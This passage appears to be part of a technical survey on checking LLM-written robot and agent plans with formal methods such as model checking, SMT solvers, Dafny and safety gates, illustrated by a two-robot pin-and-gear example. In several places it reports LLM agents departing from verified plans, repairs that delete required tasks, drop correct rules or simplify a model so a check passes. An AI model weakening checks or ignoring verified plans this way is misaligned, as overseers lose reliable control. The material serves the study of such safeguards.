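This process relies heavily on experts, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that manual validation will not scale to a cell whose rules change often. Experts also may not reliably notice a wrong formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a set of formal rules would guarantee that a team won a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose the correct answer from three options 45 per cent of the time. They leaned towards approval, and were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed the team to lose.

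Only 13 of the 62 participants considered themselves familiar with formal methods, and the formulas were longer than a typical ordering rule, so an expert reviewing a robot cell would probably do better than 45 per cent. Familiarity improved accuracy somewhat, but participants who knew formal methods tended to be overconfident. Presenting the rules as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also note that people in Greenman and colleagues' experiments overlooked G and F or added them by accident, which is the same kind of mistake as the missing G in the placing rule.

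Reviewers may be better at checking traces than formulas. In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) describe a planner for farm robots in which one language model writes the mission and another, working separately, writes the formula. A program then generates sample traces that satisfy the formula, and a reviewer decides whether they match the request. The reviewer can be a person, but the experiments used GPT-5, chosen because it came from a different company than the Claude model that wrote the formulas.

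This would work well on the pin-and-gear errors. An engineer who looked at five random traces of the plan that satisfy G (P → F Q) would have a 99.8 per cent chance of seeing at least one in which the gear leaves early. For the placing rule without its G, the chance of seeing both robots place at the same time is 98 per cent. Sampling is much less likely to catch a formula that is wrong only in rare circumstances, such as a rule that fails when a robot drops a part.

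### Rules that nobody wrote

Every safeguard so far compares a formula with a written rule, so none of them can detect a missing rule. In the cell of Lim and colleagues, for example, 3D printers make the parts, but neither of the two rules stops robot A from reaching into a printer that is still printing the pin. A plan that allows this would pass even if both rules were translated perfectly, and the plan model may not contain an event for the end of printing.

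Zuzuárregui and Carpin collected requests from farmers, one of whom asked the robot to plant a 300-foot row in a field of roughly 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, but the formula came from the farmer's request, which did not mention staying inside the field. The robot would have crossed the boundary while carrying out its instructions correctly. They conclude that such a system also needs standing rules that apply to every mission. Their system would need a richer language to express these rules, because it restricts formulas to a fragment of LTL without G, the "always" operator.

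A factory normally finds its safety rules through a risk assessment, in which people examine the equipment and its uses for hazards. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to automate part of that search. Obi and colleagues argue that checking plans against constraints catches only what an engineer thought of and is "structurally blind to everything else", so their system, SafeGate, examines each command for hazards before planning begins.

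### How SafeGate works

SafeGate gives a language model the command, a description of the scene, what is known about the person the robot is serving, and the robot's capabilities. The model works through a matrix of 12 cells. Three levels of analysis (the task itself, the surroundings and the user) cross four kinds of hazard:

- **Physical:** injury to people or damage to objects.
- **Psychological:** fear, distress or loss of privacy.
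- **Operational:** a task beyond what the robot can safely do.
- **Consequential:** an action that is safe in itself but leaves something dangerous behind, such as an object on the floor that someone could trip over.

For each hazard, the model records how severe it is, whether anything could prevent it and how certain the model is. It also lists missing information and marks which items are critical to the decision.

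The next stage matches each hazard to a template in a library that the researchers wrote by hand. Each template lists the conditions that would prevent that kind of hazard, with blanks for the objects in the command. A gate that uses fixed rules and no language model then decides whether to authorise the command. It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. It defers to a person if it is unknown whether a severe hazard can be prevented, if a hazard has no template, if critical information is missing, or if the model's assessment of a critical hazard is uncertain. Otherwise, it authorises the command.

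For an authorised command, SafeGate combines the completed templates into a contract. Some conditions in the contract must hold throughout the task, some only before a particular action, and others require an immediate stop. The planner receives the contract in plain English. SafeGate then steps through the finished plan symbolically, recording where things are and what state they are in. It checks each state against the contract using Z3, an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of constraints can hold together. If the plan still fails after a fixed number of repairs, SafeGate rejects the command. The same contract is also used to monitor execution.

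Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages, up to the gate's decision, on 230 commands. Of these, 100 were unsafe and 83 were safe. Nearly all the rest were ambiguous, and the right response to those was to ask for more information. The researchers compared SafeGate with two language models used alone and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that rely on safety constraints. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all ran on GPT-4o, an older model.

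| Method | Unsafe commands authorised (of 100) | Safe commands authorised (of 83) | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 | 28% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 43 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 10 | 72% |
| SELP | 26 | 71 | cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 | cannot defer |

SafeGate did best at separating safe commands from unsafe ones. No failures in 100 is a good result, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands, asking for clarification on only 28 per cent of them (last column), while GPT-4o alone did so on 91 per cent.

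SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulator, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. Every task in that test was hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have done equally well. The paper describes the trials on a physical robot only qualitatively.

SafeGate only partly solves the problem of missing rules. If the language model detects a hazard that has no template, the gate stops and prompts someone to write one, but if the model misses the hazard, no information about it reaches the gate and the command goes through.

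The system would also need substantial changes for a factory. Obi and colleagues wrote the templates for homes and drew the hazard categories mainly from ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots, with some ideas from the general machinery standard ISO 12100. A robot cell would need templates for its own hazards, such as two arms meeting over a fixture. The contract check would have to change too, because it steps through a plan as a single sequence of actions and would cover only one of the pin-and-gear plan's 924 traces.

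## Searching every order in which the plan could run

Model checking covers all 924 traces of the pin-and-gear plan because it searches the plan model exhaustively for a trace that violates the specification. In Lim and colleagues' system, an ordinary program builds the plan model from the task list and turns each rule into a second, smaller automaton. It then runs the two side by side through every combination of states they can reach. Once the task list and the formulas exist, the system uses the language model again only if the program reports a violation.

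A central controller runs this search because the search requires information about every robot's tasks at once. Lim and colleagues argue against leaving it to the robots' own agents, because a rule that spans two robots would then need a local version for each. Any new plan can also create dependencies that those local versions do not cover.

### From task list to plan model

The task list is a graph, with an arrow from each task to every task that has to wait for it. The program gives each task two events, a start and a completion. A task may start once all its predecessors are complete, and may complete at any point after it starts. Each state of the plan model records whether each task is waiting, running or finished.

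Six tasks with three possible conditions each would give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, but the predecessor links rule out most of them. Each robot's three tasks form a chain with only seven possible states, which leaves the 7 × 7 = 49 joint states already counted.

The model contains no durations, so a running task may finish next or only after the other robot has done everything it can. Some of the 924 traces may never happen in the real cell, for example because robot A is always much faster. The checker will therefore sometimes reject a plan that these robots would carry out safely, but a pass does not depend on how fast either robot works. Timed models can exclude some of the impossible traces.

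Lim and colleagues define a state a little differently, as the combination of all the robots' physical states, such as idle, transporting or placing. This definition is enough when each robot handles one part. But if robot A handles two parts, it is idle before the first and again before the second, and the tasks that depend on the first part may begin only during the second idle period. The state then also has to record which tasks are finished.

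### From rule to automaton

The automaton for a rule reads a trace one event at a time and stores only the information needed to check that rule. Three states are enough for the ordering rule.

| Rule state | What has happened so far | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The pin has not arrived and the gear has not left | Pin arrives: satisfied. Gear leaves: violated |
| Satisfied | The pin arrived first | Nothing |
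| Violated | The gear left first | Nothing |

The placing rule needs only two states, because it tracks only whether both robots have ever been placing at the same time. Alternate precedence, the version of the ordering rule for repeated assemblies, has the same three states as the original but returns from "satisfied" to "waiting" each time a gear departs.

Once a trace reaches a violation state, nothing that happens later can repair it. If a rule requires something to happen, a trace can also violate it by ending before that happens. The cell's completion rule, for example, requires both parts to reach the board. An empty board is normal halfway through the plan, but it is a failure if the robots have finished.

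### The depth-first search

The search works on pairs, each made of one plan state and one rule state. It keeps a list of pairs still to examine, which at first contains only the two starting states. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a pair off the list and skip it if the search has examined it before.
2. If every task in the plan is finished, apply the end-of-trace test.
3. For each event that could come next, find the plan state it leads to and work out which of the rule's basic statements are true there.
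4. Move the rule automaton accordingly. If it enters a violation state, report a violation. Otherwise, add the new pair to the list.

If the list runs out, no trace breaks the rule, and the search starts again with the next rule. Two traces that reach the same pair can continue in the same ways, so the search only has to follow one of them and never needs to go through the 924 traces individually.

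A depth-first search follows one trace as far as it goes before backing up to try another. If it tries robot B's events first, it finds a violation of the ordering rule at the third pair it examines, where robot B picks up the gear and sets off before robot A has done anything. If it tries robot A's events first, it follows a safe trace to the end, backs up, and examines 27 pairs before it finds that robot B can leave while the pin is still on its way. Both counterexamples are genuine, but the first is shorter and easier to read. A breadth-first search, which tries all traces of one event, then all traces of two, and so on, always returns a shortest counterexample.

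Suppose the engineer adds "Move pin" as a predecessor of "Move gear". This removes the 16 states in which robot B has started moving (three or more events completed) before robot A has completed its fourth event. The plan now satisfies the ordering rule, but the 33 remaining states include the one in which both robots are placing. Adding "Place pin" as a predecessor of "Place gear" removes that state and three others.

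| Plan | Joint states | Traces | Ordering rule | Placing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 49 | 924 | fails | fails |
| Pin's move before gear's move | 33 | 262 | passes | fails |
| Also pin's placing before gear's placing | 29 | 115 | passes | passes |

The last plan is stricter than the rules require. The rules allow 130 of the original traces, including 15 in which robot B places the gear first while robot A waits with the pin. The placing rule allows either order, but a predecessor link can only fix one.

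The published algorithm stops at the first violation and returns only the verdict, although the accompanying text describes a controller that collects all violations and supplies a trace for each. A program that does this has to continue to the next rule after a failure and store each pair's predecessor so that it can reconstruct the trace.

The end-of-trace test can miss violations. After the plan finishes, the algorithm gives the rule automaton one more step, in which none of the rule's statements is true, and reports a violation if the automaton enters a violation state. But this step gives the automaton the same input as many ordinary events. When robot A starts to pick up the pin, for example, none of the completion rule's statements is true, and the automaton has to stay in its waiting state. It will therefore also stay there at the end, and a plan that never places the gear will pass.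 The usual construction for LTLf avoids this by marking the automaton states in which a trace is allowed to end, so the checker reports a violation if the plan finishes in any other state.

A deadlock test would be just as easy to add, since the search already visits every reachable state. With the fixtures in the model, the test would detect the two robots stuck with their rails.

### How quickly the model grows

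If the robots' task chains are independent, every additional robot with three tasks multiplies the number of joint states by seven.

| Robots | Joint states | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 924 |
| 3 | 343 | about 17 million |
| 4 | 2,401 | about 2.3 trillion |
| 7 | 823,543 | about 10³¹ |

Seven robots is realistic, since the 23 scenes that Su and colleagues adapted from industrial sites contain between one and seven. Three tasks per robot is somewhat low, though. With ten tasks each, every robot has 21 possible situations, and seven robots have about 1.8 billion joint states.

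In a tutorial, Clarke, Biere and colleagues (2001) call this the state explosion problem and say it has held model checking back. The powers of seven are the worst case for chains of this length, because links between the robots remove states, as they did in the example. A plan in which the robots mostly wait for each other is therefore easy to check. Plans with a lot of parallel work, which production planners want, are the hardest to check.

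Lim and colleagues measured the cost in three assembly scenarios, with twenty trials of each.

| Scenario | Robots | Parts | Rules | Pairs explored | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 170 | 0.10 s |
| S2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1,378 | 1.53 s |
| S3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14,618 | 25.46 s |

The paper attributes the rapid growth partly to restarting the search for every rule, but this can't account for much of it. The number of rules only doubles from S1 to S3, while the number of explored pairs grows 86-fold. The number of pairs per rule rises from roughly 85 in S1 to 459 in S2 and 3,655 in S3. This 43-fold increase is close to the 49-fold increase from 7² for two robots to 7⁴ for four.

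The time grows even faster, about 255-fold. Each pair took around 0.6 milliseconds in S1 and 1.7 in S3, perhaps because a state that describes four robots takes longer to build and compare. Twenty-five seconds is acceptable for a plan that a factory makes once and runs for a week, but less so if the system must recheck the plan after every repair or while an urgent order waits. At the S3 rate, 823,543 states would take about 24 minutes per rule, and 1.8 billion would take five weeks. A dedicated model checker can process many thousands of states per second, so a better implementation would be much faster, but the number of states would still multiply in the same way.

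### Ways to search less

For a plan as simple as the pin-and-gear one, following the predecessor links between tasks gives the same results with much less computation. The ordering rule holds in every trace if and only if a chain of these links leads from "Move pin" to "Move gear". Without such a chain, the robots can finish every task that "Move gear" depends on, then start "Move gear" while "Move pin" is still waiting. Two tasks are guaranteed not to overlap if and only if a chain leads from one to the other. A program can follow such chains through thousands of tasks almost instantly.

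The case study by Lim and colleagues uses only ordering and mutual exclusion rules, so it may not have needed a search through states. Skipping this search works only if tasks wait for nothing except their predecessors. If robots also wait for fixtures, or a rule requires counting repeated events with the same label, the checker has to search the states.

Partial-order reduction shortens the search by skipping orders that make no difference. Alur, Brayton and colleagues explain in *Partial-Order Reduction in Symbolic State-Space Exploration* that different orders of independent events are equivalent, so for many properties the search needs to follow only one of them. In the example, the two robots' picks are independent. Their four events can interleave in six ways, passing through nine states in all, and every order ends with each robot holding its part. Following just one order visits five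 states, and by continuing from the last of these, the search will still find the gear leaving early.

Symbolic model checking uses formulas to describe sets of states instead of listing each state. For example, the 33 states of the partly repaired plan are those in which robot A has completed at least four events or robot B at most two, so one short formula describes them all. The formula would be no longer if each of the two conditions covered many more states. The checker starts from the formula for the initial state, computes a formula for everything reachable in one more event, and repeats this until no new states appear. It then checks whether the result overlaps with the forbidden states. In *Symbolic model checking: 10^20 states and beyond*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990) stored such formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs for true-or-false functions. The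 gain depends on the states having a regular structure, because the diagram for an irregular set can become as unmanageable as the list it replaces.

Compositional methods simplify each robot's model before combining them. Checking the placing rule on the original plan requires knowing only whether each robot is before, in or after its placing task. Each robot then has three situations instead of seven, so two robots have nine joint states instead of 49, and four robots have 81 instead of 2,401. The reduction is smaller when the robots depend more on each other. After the first repair, the simplified models also have to keep the pin's arrival and the gear's departure, because one now waits for the other, and the 33 states shrink only to 13.

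In *A Framework for Compositional Synthesis of Modular Nonblocking Supervisors*, Mohajerani, Malik and Fabian (2014) handled systems with more than 10¹⁴ reachable states in under 30 seconds this way. Their program constructed supervisors, which are controllers that keep a system from getting stuck, rather than checking a finished plan. Lim and colleagues name symbolic and compositional methods as their next step, and suggest that larger plants will need separate checks for each subsystem.

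Another method, bounded model checking, writes one large logical formula that is satisfiable only if a trace of a given length starts correctly, follows the model at every step and breaks the rule. A satisfiability solver then looks for a solution. For most systems, this method can find errors but not rule them out, because a longer trace might still fail. It can rule them out for a task plan without repetition, because the plan's traces have a maximum length. Every complete trace of the pin-and-gear plan, for example, has exactly twelve events, so if the solver finds no violation within twelve events, the plan has none.

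### Asking a solver for a bad schedule

An SMT solver makes it possible to leave out states altogether and describe the plan with times. Each of the six tasks gets a start time and a finish time. A task finishes after it starts, and it starts no earlier than its predecessors finish. Mutual exclusion between the two placing tasks is then a choice between two inequalities:

finish(place pin) ≤ start(place gear)  or  finish(place gear) ≤ start(place pin)

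Scheduling programs have long used this encoding. *Solving the Resource Constrained Project Scheduling Problem with Generalized Precedences* (2010) assigns one true-or-false variable to each pair of activities that cannot overlap. If the variable is true, the first activity ends before the second starts, and if it is false, the second ends before the first starts. The solver tries values for these variables and checks whether any schedule fits them.

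To check a plan, the engineer has to give the solver the plan's links and the opposite of the mutual exclusion rule, namely that each placing task starts before the other finishes. If the engineer gives it the rule itself, the solver returns a timetable in which the robots take turns. This shows only that at least one safe execution exists, which is true even of the original plan, where most executions are unsafe. With the opposite of the rule, the solver can return a counterexample for the original plan, such as a timetable in which both robots pick during the first second, move during the next and place during the third. For the repaired plan, "Place gear" would have to start both after and before "Place pin" finishes, so no solution exists and the rule holds.

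The encoding stays small as the plan grows, with two time variables per task and one choice of order for each pair of tasks that compete for a resource. The difficulty lies in searching the combinations of these choices. Ten tasks that share a fixture already form 45 pairs. *SMT Solvers for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2018), a comparison of solvers for automated production, notes that job-shop scheduling is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. No such method is known. Practical solvers avoid most of the search by remembering which combinations of choices have failed and why.

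The solvers are also still improving. Most scheduling constraints only limit the difference between two times, and specialised reasoning about differences is faster than general arithmetic. *Global Difference Constraint Propagation for Constraint Programming* (2026) reports excellent results on scheduling benchmarks after adding such reasoning to the solver Huub, which had previously treated each constraint separately. In *Continuous Optimization for Satisfiability Modulo Theories on Linear Real Arithmetic* (2026), a new method was 14 to 41 times as fast as six established solvers on scheduling problems with non-overlap and task-dependency constraints. However, scheduling benchmarks mostly measure how quickly a solver finds a timetable. That speed helps when a plan is faulty, because the solver is looking for a timetable in which the plan fails, but passing a plan requires proof that no such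 timetable exists.

### Plans as programs

Automata with a fixed list of states have trouble with plans that depend on measurements. Suppose robot A measures the pin and fetches another if the diameter is wrong. The diameter could be any number, so the checker cannot give each value its own state. Program verifiers, such as the one built into the programming language Dafny, handle this by reasoning about all values at once. A Dafny programmer states what must be true before and after each piece of code, and an automatic prover tries to show that the code always meets this specification.

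Verifying an arbitrary program this way takes work. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step process in which the coding agent Claude Code writes specifications, code and proofs and revises them in response to the verifier's errors. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this work by restricting what a plan can contain. The system is for software agents that handle tasks such as airline bookings. A language model writes the plan as states connected by transitions, using a small language that resembles Python. Each transition has at most one tool call and a condition for when the agent may take it. A program translates the plan into statements that Dafny must prove before the agent calls any tool.

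Dafny checks that every tool call meets that tool's requirements and that every possible execution obeys the policy rules. It also checks a property called progress, which means that every state is reachable and the plan always has at least one possible next step, whatever values the earlier steps return. If the robot's plan had one branch for pins under 5 millimetres and another for pins over 5 millimetres, the progress check would fail because a pin of exactly 5 millimetres would leave the robot with no next step.

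To check the policy rules, the translation adds a step counter and a log of tool calls. One airline rule allows the agent to cancel a booking only after confirming that the passenger has not flown any part of it. At the end of every path through the plan, Dafny must prove that each cancellation in the log has an earlier, successful confirmation for the same booking. This is a precedence constraint like the one for the pin and the gear, but it also requires both events to concern the same item.

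The language model often needed several attempts to write a plan that Dafny accepted. With GPT-5.4-mini and up to eight retries, 38 of 60 plans passed. When the model could use a library of verified sub-plans, 65 of 68 passed, nearly half on the first attempt. As in other compositional methods, Dafny treats a sub-plan like a single tool call and relies on its stated requirements and results. A factory could verify "fetch a part from the printer" once and reuse it in every plan.

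He and colleagues say their guarantee requires plans without loops and an accurate description of each tool, and that the prover may fail to reach an answer. The agent also has to follow the plan, and theirs sometimes did not. On 50 airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced policy violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. The violations disappeared only when a runtime monitor blocked them. A robot controller that executes each step as written has less freedom to depart from a plan than a language model does.

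The larger obstacle for a robot cell is that these plans run one step at a time. Dafny checks every branch and every measured value, but a plan for two robots working in parallel would need a branch for each order in which their steps could interleave.

An ordinary compiler checks much less than a search through every possible order. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that rejects household robot programs with undefined variables, arguments of the wrong type or commands whose prerequisites are missing, such as a navigation command before the robot has started mapping. The system leaves collision checks until execution because furniture may have moved.

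Many planning systems check even less than that. *OSDAG* (2026), a scheduler for several robots, accepts a task from a language model if the robot can reach the object and perform the action, and if the listed dependencies refer to tasks that exist. The unsafe pin-and-gear plan meets all three conditions, and so would two tasks that each wait for the other. The supervisor in *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* (2026) checks more than OSDAG does. It recomputes precedence, skills, payload and battery charge for a whole schedule, so it can catch a robot that would run out of power, which the pin-and-gear model could not represent. But its suggested fixes, such as swapping steps 5 and 6, show that it works on only one numbered sequence.

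Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. They found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable while preserving the meaning of the requirements and the usefulness of the agent. Here, a complete checker is one that never rejects a correct plan. Exhaustive search of a finite plan model is both sound and complete, but growth in the number of states limits its scalability. The reviewers also rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, usually because only one or two studies in a narrow area supported the claim.

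### Language models as translators and judges

The checkers described so far all need their input in a formal language. A language model can translate a plan that exists only as English text, but the guarantee then covers only the translation. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 turn English plans from a simplified version of PlanBench into models for NuSMV, an established model checker, and write a formula for the goal. About 7 per cent of the results were unusable, and the verdict was correct for 95.9 per cent of the remaining plans.

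When asked directly whether each plan was valid, GPT-5 was right 99.6 per cent of the time and took a third as long as it did with the model checker. The extra mistakes in the model-checking approach came from translating the plans into models, not from the checker itself. In roughly nine in ten of them, the system rejected a valid plan. Some of GPT-5's models also passed the check although they did not fully reflect the plan. With the older GPT-4o, a third of the translations were unusable and the verdicts on the rest were little better than guesses.

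This comparison favours direct judgement more than a comparison using robot-cell plans would. Each PlanBench plan is a single sequence, and the translated models contain a stage counter that forces the actions to run in the listed order. An exhaustive search therefore follows only one trace and adds little to a careful reading. With 924 traces, or 2.3 trillion, reading becomes much harder, while the search still covers them all. Lim and colleagues also avoid this translation step, because their plan is already a structured task list.

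The same caution applies to solvers. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), a language model is prompted to write Python code that uses Z3, the solver in SafeGate, to search for a plan of up to 100 steps. If the model leaves a constraint out of the code, Z3 may return a plan that violates it.

Some systems use temporal logic but let a language model judge the plan. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) checks plans for household robots. One language model translates the task into a formula, and a program checks the formula's syntax. A language model then goes through the plan a few neighbouring actions at a time, deciding whether to keep, move or remove each action or add a missing one. Its prompt includes the basic statements from the formula, but no program checks the plan against the formula.

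The formula also made little difference to the results. Grigorev and colleagues compared the corrected plans with reference plans and counted the actions out of position. The full system, using a Claude model, left 9.5 such errors per plan. Removing the formula raised this to 9.8, and removing the language-model check raised it to 16.5. The check therefore helped, but the plans still lacked about ten required actions each. These figures come from small or older models, and current ones would do better.

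A judge of this kind can catch errors that no written rule covers. In an example from Grigorev and colleagues, it detects that a plan for making tea never adds any tea, whereas a model checker would pass the plan unless the specification mentioned tea. The judge is therefore a reasonable companion to a formal check, but it is not sound, however high its average accuracy. Its limited view is a particular weakness for robot cells. Grigorev and colleagues got their best results with a window of five actions, and a window of seven did worse than one of three. In a long task list, two robots' conflicting tasks can easily be too far apart to fit in a five-action window, and the researchers acknowledge that their system has difficulty with tasks that run in parallel.

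## Repairing a plan that fails the check

When a plan fails, the language model that wrote it usually revises it. In the system of Lim and colleagues, the controller returns the failed plan to the model with the broken rule and a counterexample. The model writes a revised plan, and the checker verifies the whole plan again, because a change made to satisfy one rule can affect whether the plan satisfies the others. This repeats until a plan passes or the model runs out of attempts.

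The loop follows a method from program synthesis called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. One program proposes a candidate, another looks for a case where the candidate fails, and that case guides the next proposal. A language model can propose almost anything, including a plan that has already failed. Lim and colleagues cap the number of attempts and leave open whether the loop converges.

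### What the model gets back

For the pin-and-gear plan, feedback in their format would look roughly like this.

| Part of the feedback | Content |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Fix the unsafe plan before execution begins |
| Failed plan | The task list, in which "Move gear" waits only for "Pick gear" |
| Broken rule | Robot A must finish moving the pin before robot B starts moving the gear |
| Counterexample | Robot B starts picking the gear, finishes picking it and starts moving it |
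| Context | The available robots, functions and locations |
| Answer format | Tasks with their predecessors, and a reason for each change |

The plan needs one more link to make "Move gear" wait for "Move pin". The model has to infer this link because the counterexample shows only that the gear left too early.

Lim and colleagues did not measure which parts of the feedback matter, but Hall and Eiers (2026) did so for a different task in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what a dialysis machine must do in 65 situations, and an SMT solver checked each answer against the machine's safety requirements. Without feedback, 55.4 per cent of the answers were correct. Telling the model only that an answer was wrong raised this to 58.5 per cent, and naming the broken requirements raised it to 80 per cent. When the feedback also included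 a counterexample, the model answered all but one question correctly.

A counterexample probably helps a model less in repairing a task plan than in the dialysis test. In that test, the counterexample is a machine state that meets the requirements but contradicts the model's answer, so it can contain the correct answer. For example, if the model wrongly left an alarm off, the alarm is on in the counterexample. A counterexample to a plan is one bad order of events, and the model still has to find a change that rules out every similar order.

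The checker could suggest changes to the plan. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) reports tests in TextWorld, a text-based game environment. Feedback that located an invalid command and listed the valid alternatives worked much better than a plain error message. Giving only the location was not enough, and feedback in prose worked about as well as feedback in labelled fields. For a task plan, the alternatives would be the links that would make the broken rule hold.

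Giving the model a record of its earlier attempts may also help. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026), a language model writes heuristics for a planning program, and each repair prompt includes all previous versions and how they failed. The prompt that Lim and colleagues describe has no section for earlier plans.

### Repairs that cause new problems

If the model adds the missing link, the plan satisfies the ordering rule but still breaks the placing rule, which the checker reports next. The model might then make "Pick pin" wait for "Place gear" so that robot B finishes before robot A starts. It would also have to remove the link it just added, or the two robots would wait for each other. The new plan has only one trace, which satisfies the placing rule but breaks the ordering rule again, because the gear leaves before the pin. If the model then goes back to its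 previous plan, the loop can alternate between the two plans until it runs out of attempts.

*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for household robots that guards against cycles during automatic repair. The planner records every version of the plan and stops if an edit leads back to an earlier one. It also keeps the best version so far, because a later edit can make the plan worse.

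A repair can also remove part of the work. A model told that two robots must not place parts at the same time could delete "Place gear". The completion rule catches this if the rule comes from the product request. *CIR+CVN* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in a repair loop for concurrent programs. The language model corrects one fault at a time, and when none remain, the checker tests whether the program can still reach its goal.

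In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) report a case in which repair narrowed what the checker covered. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write coordination protocols for software agents in 48 tasks, some of them set in factories. A model checker passed 30 protocols at the first attempt and the other 18 after one to four repairs. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repair attempts, but five followed a search that ran out of time. Those five were repaired by lowering a limit on queued messages or simplifying how the modelled agents retry failed steps. A pass after such a repair is valid only for the simplified protocol, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that simplification can remove behaviour the original task needed.

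The model should not be able to change the rules during repair. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model writes both the plan and the formulas, and a program looks for contradictions between them. In the paper's example, two trucks deliver objects and an arm unloads them. The first plan runs delivery and unloading in parallel, although one formula requires a truck to arrive before the arm unloads it. The model can revise either the plan or the formula, so it could remove the contradiction by dropping a correct rule. Lim and colleagues avoid this because an expert approves the rules and the repair prompt asks only for a new plan.

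Even with the order corrected, the two trucks in the example reach the same moment of conflict, arriving together at the point where their routes cross. Only a later stage that models their motion detects this second fault. With GPT-5, the whole system met the original request in 87.9 per cent of cases across seven scenarios.

### The Penn State case study

Lim and colleagues tested their loop with GPT-5 in the same trials that supplied their checking times, twenty for each of the three assembly scenarios. The model received the product request and the safety rules in plain English. In the comparison condition, it wrote a plan from these alone. In the other, the checker tested the plan and the model could repair it up to five times. The researchers measured rule satisfaction, the percentage of safety rules that the resulting plans satisfied.

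| Scenario | Robots | Ordering rules | Mutual exclusion rules | GPT-5 alone | With checking and repair | Average repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 92.5% | 1.8 |
| S2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 75.93% | 91.67% | 2.2 |
| S3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 86.25% | 3.9 |

Rule satisfaction rose in every scenario, but the largest scenario needed about twice as many repairs as the smallest and still ended with the lowest score. These rates describe only this experiment. Models newer than GPT-5 are available and may write better first plans that need fewer repairs.

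Rule satisfaction is the percentage of individual rules met, but a factory needs to know how many whole plans it can use. If the researchers scored every rule in all twenty trials, the final percentages can be converted into numbers of violations, which limit how many plans can have met every rule.

| Scenario | Rules scored | Remaining violations | Plans that met every rule (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
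| S1 | 40 | 3 | 17 or 18 |
| S2 | 60 | 5 | 15 to 18 |
| S3 | 80 | 11 | 9 to 17 |

The paper does not report a success rate for whole plans. In S3, a plan can break up to four rules, so the 11 violations could fall in as few as three plans or as many as 11. Anywhere from 45 to 85 per cent of the S3 plans may therefore have been usable.

One baseline figure, 75.93 per cent, does not fit this calculation. No whole number of rules out of 60 gives that percentage, but 41 out of 54 does. Three rules in each of 18 trials make 54, so two baseline trials may be missing from the score. The paper does not explain the difference.

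The baseline percentages also do not show how the plans failed. In S1, 50 per cent could mean that ten plans were faultless and ten broke both rules, or that all twenty broke exactly one. The second possibility is plausible, because half the rules in both S1 and S3 concern ordering and the other half mutual exclusion. A model that always followed one type and always broke the other would score 50 per cent in both. Results for each type of rule would show whether this happened.

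### Is it the feedback or the extra attempts?

With checking, GPT-5 could write up to six plans per trial, while the comparison condition allowed no repairs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra attempts. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of theorem proving, makes this point about repair experiments generally and notes that repeated sampling is a strong baseline. A fairer comparison would have had GPT-5 write six plans from scratch and let the checker choose one that passed.

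How well generating a new plan would work depends on how the first plans fail. If half of all new plans were correct and each attempt were independent, the chance of six attempts all failing would be 1 in 64. If nearly every plan contained the same mistake, new attempts would rarely help, and the model would need feedback on the error.

Results from other fields vary on whether a checker's feedback works better than starting over. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) found that, on randomly generated grids, feedback raised the share of verified cases by about 14 percentage points over independent restarts. On another group of problems, restarts closed most of the gap. The paper also cites earlier work on deterministic tasks in which new attempts did as well as feedback.

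Repair can make plans worse if the loop runs too long. In a stress test in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), the share of valid plans rose from 45 to 87 per cent after two rounds. The researchers then introduced a mismatch into the prompts, and by the sixth round only 12 per cent were valid. In a larger set of 500 stress-test cases, 55 per cent included a repair that turned a correct plan into an incorrect one. An exhaustive checker prevents this particular damage because the loop stops as soon as a plan passes.

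### Refusing the plan

A plan that still fails after five repairs does not have to cause an unsafe execution if the controller blocks it from running. The 11 violations left in S3 would then be in plans that never ran, and between 3 and 11 product requests would be left without a usable plan. Without a checker, nothing would have stopped the violations in GPT-5's first plans from reaching the cell.

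*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, a review by Samani and Atkeson (2026), discusses an early experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. A conventional validation program accepted 40 of GPT-4's 100 initial plans, and 88 were valid after feedback and revision. The validator blocks the other 12, so a robot that required its approval would execute only valid plans, however often the model made mistakes.

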